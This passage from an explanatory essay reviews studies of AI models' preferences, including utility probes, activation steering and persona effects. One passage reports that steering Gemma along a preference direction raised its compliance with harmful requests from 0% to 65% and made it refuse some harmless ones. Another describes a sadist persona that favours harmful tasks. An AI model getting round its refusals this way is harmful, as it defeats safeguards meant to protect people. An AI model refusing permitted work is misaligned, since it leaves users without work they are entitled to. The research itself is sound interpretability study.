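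They also ran a small test of effort, counting how many times models tried to send bitcoin to a named recipient with a tool that always failed. Models made more attempts for recipients whose donations they had rated more highly, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. There were at most 17 recipients, so a correlation as large as 0.42 would arise by chance nearly one time in ten. Models could also have given up early because they were cautious about dubious recipients. Even so, the result is a reason not to conclude from the essays that preferences never affect effort.

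### Selecting and trying

Measured preferences predict behaviour best in tasks where the model again chooses among the same options, such as recommending a charity, dividing a donation or picking an activity "at random". They predict refusals and persistence less well, and have little or no detectable effect on the accuracy of answers or the quality of writing.

Slama and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the weak effect on performance. Training a model to be helpful may teach it to do good work regardless of its preferences, in which case those preferences might still affect its behaviour in situations the training didn't cover. Or the preferences may be learned associations, strong enough to produce a consistent ranking but not to guide action. Repeating the experiments at several stages of a model's training would help distinguish between these explanations. If performance depends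 on preferences before helpfulness training but not after, the first is more likely.

The second explanation resembles a possibility raised earlier, that the model favours whichever description sounds more pleasant. Such a model would prefer the charity that sounds more pleasant, recommend it, and pick it when asked to choose at random, but we would not expect it to write a better essay on the charity's behalf. Transfer from one kind of selection to another therefore can't rule out this possibility.

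The giraffe bet could be adapted to test whether fitted utilities predict behaviour outside the choices they were fitted to. A researcher could take two outcomes from a model's fitted ranking, attach one to estimates above the threshold and the other to estimates below it, and then swap them. Because the model would answer with a number, it couldn't favour an outcome just by repeating its description, and would have to work out which numbers lead to which outcome. If the gap in fitted utility predicted the size of the shift in estimates better than the pleasantness of the wording did, the utilities would be predicting something the model does to bring an outcome about.

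## Evidence from internal activations

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems are about behaviour alone, so they don't rule out using evidence about how a model arrives at its answers. With open models, researchers can record the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, and change those numbers to see whether the answer changes.

### Reading a utility from activations

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its *activations*, and revises the list in a series of steps called layers. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, has 5,376 activations per token at each layer. A *linear probe* predicts something from these numbers by giving each one a weight:

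$$\hat{u} = w \cdot h + b$$

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant and $\hat{u}$ the predicted utility. The researcher has the model read an outcome, records the activations at one token and layer, and chooses w and b so that the predictions are close to the fitted utilities. She then tests the probe on outcomes she did not use to fit it. She needs this test because, with 5,376 weights and 500 outcomes, the probe could fit almost any set of numbers, including random ones.

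Mazeika and colleagues trained probes on models' activations to give each outcome a mean and a variance, using the model's forced choices. The model read each outcome by itself, so the activations couldn't depend on the outcome's position or on the alternative. The probes predicted choices better in larger models and at deeper layers, and in the largest models they were nearly as accurate as the directly fitted utilities. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the models contain representations of utility.

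But a probe learns whatever predicts the numbers it was trained on. If a model always picked the longer description, the probe would learn to measure length and be very accurate. If averaging over the two orders had turned a slight preference into a near tie, the probe would learn the near tie.

A more worrying possibility is that a probe for utility measures how pleasant a description sounds, because models do represent pleasantness. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) finds a direction for good news in the activations of three small models, where a *direction* is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the activations. Adding this direction made emotionally neutral prompts register as more positive. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) finds a single direction in Qwen2.5-14B that affects the model's value judgements,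 its reading of sentiment and its judgements about what is true. A probe for utility might therefore instead measure how ready the model is to agree with the description.

### Predicting which task a model picks

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, went further than Mazeika and colleagues in testing what a probe measures. They offered Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B two tasks at a time, in random order, and had the model choose which to complete. The 6,000 tasks included real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They then fitted a utility to each task and trained a probe on 4,000 of the tasks.

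On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. If the predictions and utilities are normally distributed, the Gemma probe puts about one pair in six in the wrong order, and the Qwen probe about one in nine. When Gilg and colleagues left a whole topic, such as coding, out of the training and tested the probe on that topic, the correlations fell only to 0.83 and 0.87.

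They compared this with a probe trained on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that summarises a text as a list of numbers. The encoder probe did worse, especially on new topics, so the choosing model's activations predict its choices better than a general summary of the task does. However, the encoder has only 8 billion parameters, so part of the difference may be that the larger choosing models understand the tasks better.

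A better test is to change the preference while keeping the task the same. Gilg and colleagues added instructions such as "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese", and the probe's scores for tasks about cheese changed along with the model's choices (correlation of about 0.95). They also changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography to make the character either fascinated or bored by a subject. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the score changed more for the task about that subject than for any of the other 49 tasks.

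Task length can't explain these results, because it didn't change. The pleasantness of the wording is harder to exclude, because the model may carry the pleasant tone of "adore" or the unpleasant tone of "hate" over from the instruction to anything about cheese.

### Pushing along the direction

A probe can also detect something that predicts the model's choice without affecting it. To test whether the model uses what the probe detects, researchers *steer* the model by adding a direction to its activations while it runs.

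Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction to Gemma's activations on the tokens of one task and subtracted it on the tokens of the other. At their strongest setting, the change was 6% of the average size of the activations. Gemma then chose the task with the added direction about 99% of the time, and when they swapped the addition and subtraction, it chose that same task about 1% of the time. A random direction of the same size had no effect. This is much stronger evidence than prediction, because it shows that changing these activations changes the choice.

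Steering still doesn't tell us what the direction represents. If a model chose by length and we pushed along its direction for length, its choices would change just as reliably. Pushing along the direction in Gemma throughout a conversation also raised the model's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and pushing the other way made it refuse some harmless ones. The direction might represent something like willingness to do a task, which would predict task choices very well but might have little to do with whether the model prefers one state of the world to another.

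Steering barely worked on Qwen in a pilot with ten pairs of tasks. Qwen's probe was more accurate than Gemma's, but reversing the push changed the choice rate by only about 6 percentage points, compared with 94 on Gemma. Gilg and colleagues suggest this may be because each token passes through only some parts of Qwen's network.

Another possible reason is that the direction that best predicts preference is often the wrong one for steering. Suppose one activation equals the model's preference plus noise, and a second contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which cancels the noise. But steering along the probe's direction would also lower the second activation, which has nothing to do with preference.

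Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied this difference for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. They compared a range of directions, from ones that correct for such noise to the plain difference between the average activations of two classes, such as positive and negative reviews. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was either the plain difference itself or closer to it than the best direction for probing. A researcher could therefore try steering Qwen along the difference between its average activations for tasks it usually picks and tasks it usually rejects. If that also failed, the case against a usable preference direction in Qwen would be stronger.

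Steering also doesn't show that the model normally depends on the direction. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from Gemma's activations, 98–99% of choices stayed the same. Removing random directions changed more choices. Gilg and colleagues think the model's choice is probably spread over many directions, so the model can do without this one. They also mention that removing one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to matter, but this fits poorly with the effect of removing random directions.

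### Keeping every word the same

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, ruled out differences in the visible wording. They had a model write short passages about being in two imaginary places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They then had it process the same text again and, during the passages about one zone, added to its activations a direction derived from descriptions of good and bad feelings. They stopped adding it before asking the model which zone it would like to continue in.

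In five of seven open models, a positive push made the model more likely to choose that zone, a negative push made it less likely, and stronger pushes had larger effects. The text was identical in every condition, so the difference had to come from what the model had stored while processing it. The effect was not robust in Qwen3 32B or in Gemma 3 27B, which Gilg and colleagues steered easily.

Pleasantness could still be involved. The direction came from pleasant and unpleasant passages, so the model might have stored the zone as if it had read a more pleasant description of it. Berg and Kaiser also rewrote the passages to describe another person's visits. In the three models they tested, steering the model on those passages moved its choice about as much as steering it on its own "visits" had. This suggests that the model stores something like "this is a good place", which it applies to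 anyone choosing, regardless of how the visit supposedly felt to the model.

They also repeated the experiment at several stages in the training of OLMo 2 32B. The direction for good and bad feelings was nearly the same at every stage, but it had little effect on choices until the model was trained on pairs of better and worse answers. A probe would presumably have detected the feelings in the passages at every stage, so the causal test was needed to show when they began to affect choices.

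### The model or the character

A model can play many characters, and each may rank options differently. Gilg and colleagues fitted separate utilities to the choices Gemma made as its default assistant and as six other characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and a sadist called Damien Kross. The sadist's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's.

If the assistant's probe could only detect what the assistant likes, its predictions should have correlated with the sadist's utilities about as negatively as the assistant's own utilities do. But when Gilg and colleagues applied the probe to activations recorded while Gemma played the sadist, its predictions had a weak positive correlation of 0.24 with the sadist's utilities. For all 42 ways of training a probe on one character and testing it on another, the probe did better than the similarity between the two characters' rankings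 would suggest.

They also compared the probe's scores for completed harmful tasks and harmless versions of them. For the assistant, the harmless versions scored higher by 4.52 on average, and for the sadist, the harmful ones scored higher by 1.15. The text encoder's probe scored the harmless versions higher in both cases. The sadist's reversal occurred only in Gemma, and only with scores taken at the end of the model's answer. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's message in both models, the gap shrank but did not reverse.

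Steering along the assistant's direction also worked for the other characters, moving their choices from about 5% to 95% on average. The sadist chose harmless tasks when Gilg and colleagues pushed those. This suggests that the direction doesn't just make the model follow its character instructions more closely, since that would have moved him towards harmful tasks whichever task was pushed.

I think the ranking belongs to the character, while some of the machinery that turns a ranking into a choice belongs to the model, so characters can share that machinery and still rank options differently. Gilg and colleagues also looked for a single hidden ranking beneath all the characters, perhaps the assistant's. They checked what remained in the probes' predictions after accounting for the characters used in training and testing. The remainder resembled the assistant's utilities no more than it resembled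 those of several other characters.

Characters may not always share the same internal mechanisms. After Qwen itself was trained to be a sadist, instead of being given the character in a prompt, probes barely transferred between the original and the retrained model, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes did transfer to characters created by training, so the result may depend on the model or on how much the training changes it. A utility function fitted without any character instructions describes the default assistant, and even a probe that works well for the assistant may fail after further training.

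### Indifference or position bias

Internal evidence could also help with the model that picks whichever of x and y comes first. Indifference and a position bias that hides a slight preference for x predict different internal measurements:

| Measurement | Indifferent | Slight preference, hidden by position bias |
|---|---|---|
| Probe scores for x and y, each read alone | About equal | Higher for x |
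| Push towards x needed before the model picks it in both orders | Small | Large enough to outweigh the bias |
| Internal pull towards the first option when one option is clearly better | Weak or absent | Present, but outweighed |

For the first measurement, the researcher should train the probe only on pairs where swapping the options doesn't change the choice. Otherwise the probe may learn the ties created by averaging over the two orders. Even then, equal scores wouldn't show that the model has considered x and y and found them equally good, because a probe assigns a score to any text, just as a forced choice produces an answer to any question.

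The third measurement requires a way to separate a tendency to choose a position from a preference for a task. Gilg and colleagues took a first step by copying Gemma's activations at the end of one prompt into another prompt that listed the same two tasks in the opposite order. This changed the model's choice in about 84% of a sample of cases. When the second prompt contained two unrelated tasks, copying the activations changed the choice in about 31%. Those changes must come from a signal for a position, since the first prompt contained no information about the new tasks. Gilg and colleagues attribute the difference between the two rates to a signal for the preferred task. That is less certain, because the two signals point to different options when the order is reversed.

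Offering identical options is a simpler way to isolate position bias. We saw that Buchanan and Foster found a far stronger bias in Gemma 4 when the two portfolios were identical than when they differed, which seems to support the view that the bias reflects indifference. *Maya a1* (2026) studies a model that picks an option without generating text token by token. Training this model on shuffled options removed most of the cases where reordering realistic options changed the answer, but the model still favoured certain positions when all the options were identical. A bias that appears only between equal options may therefore be left over from training, and need not indicate indifference.

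A researcher could test this by finding the direction that distinguishes identical options from clearly different ones, and adding it to the model's activations when the model has a clear favourite. If the model then answers "A" even when the options are swapped, the direction might represent either equality or a bias towards the first option. She could then repeat the question with "equal" as a permitted answer. If adding the direction now makes the model answer "equal", then "A" was probably its way of expressing indifference. If it still answers "A", position bias is the better explanation.
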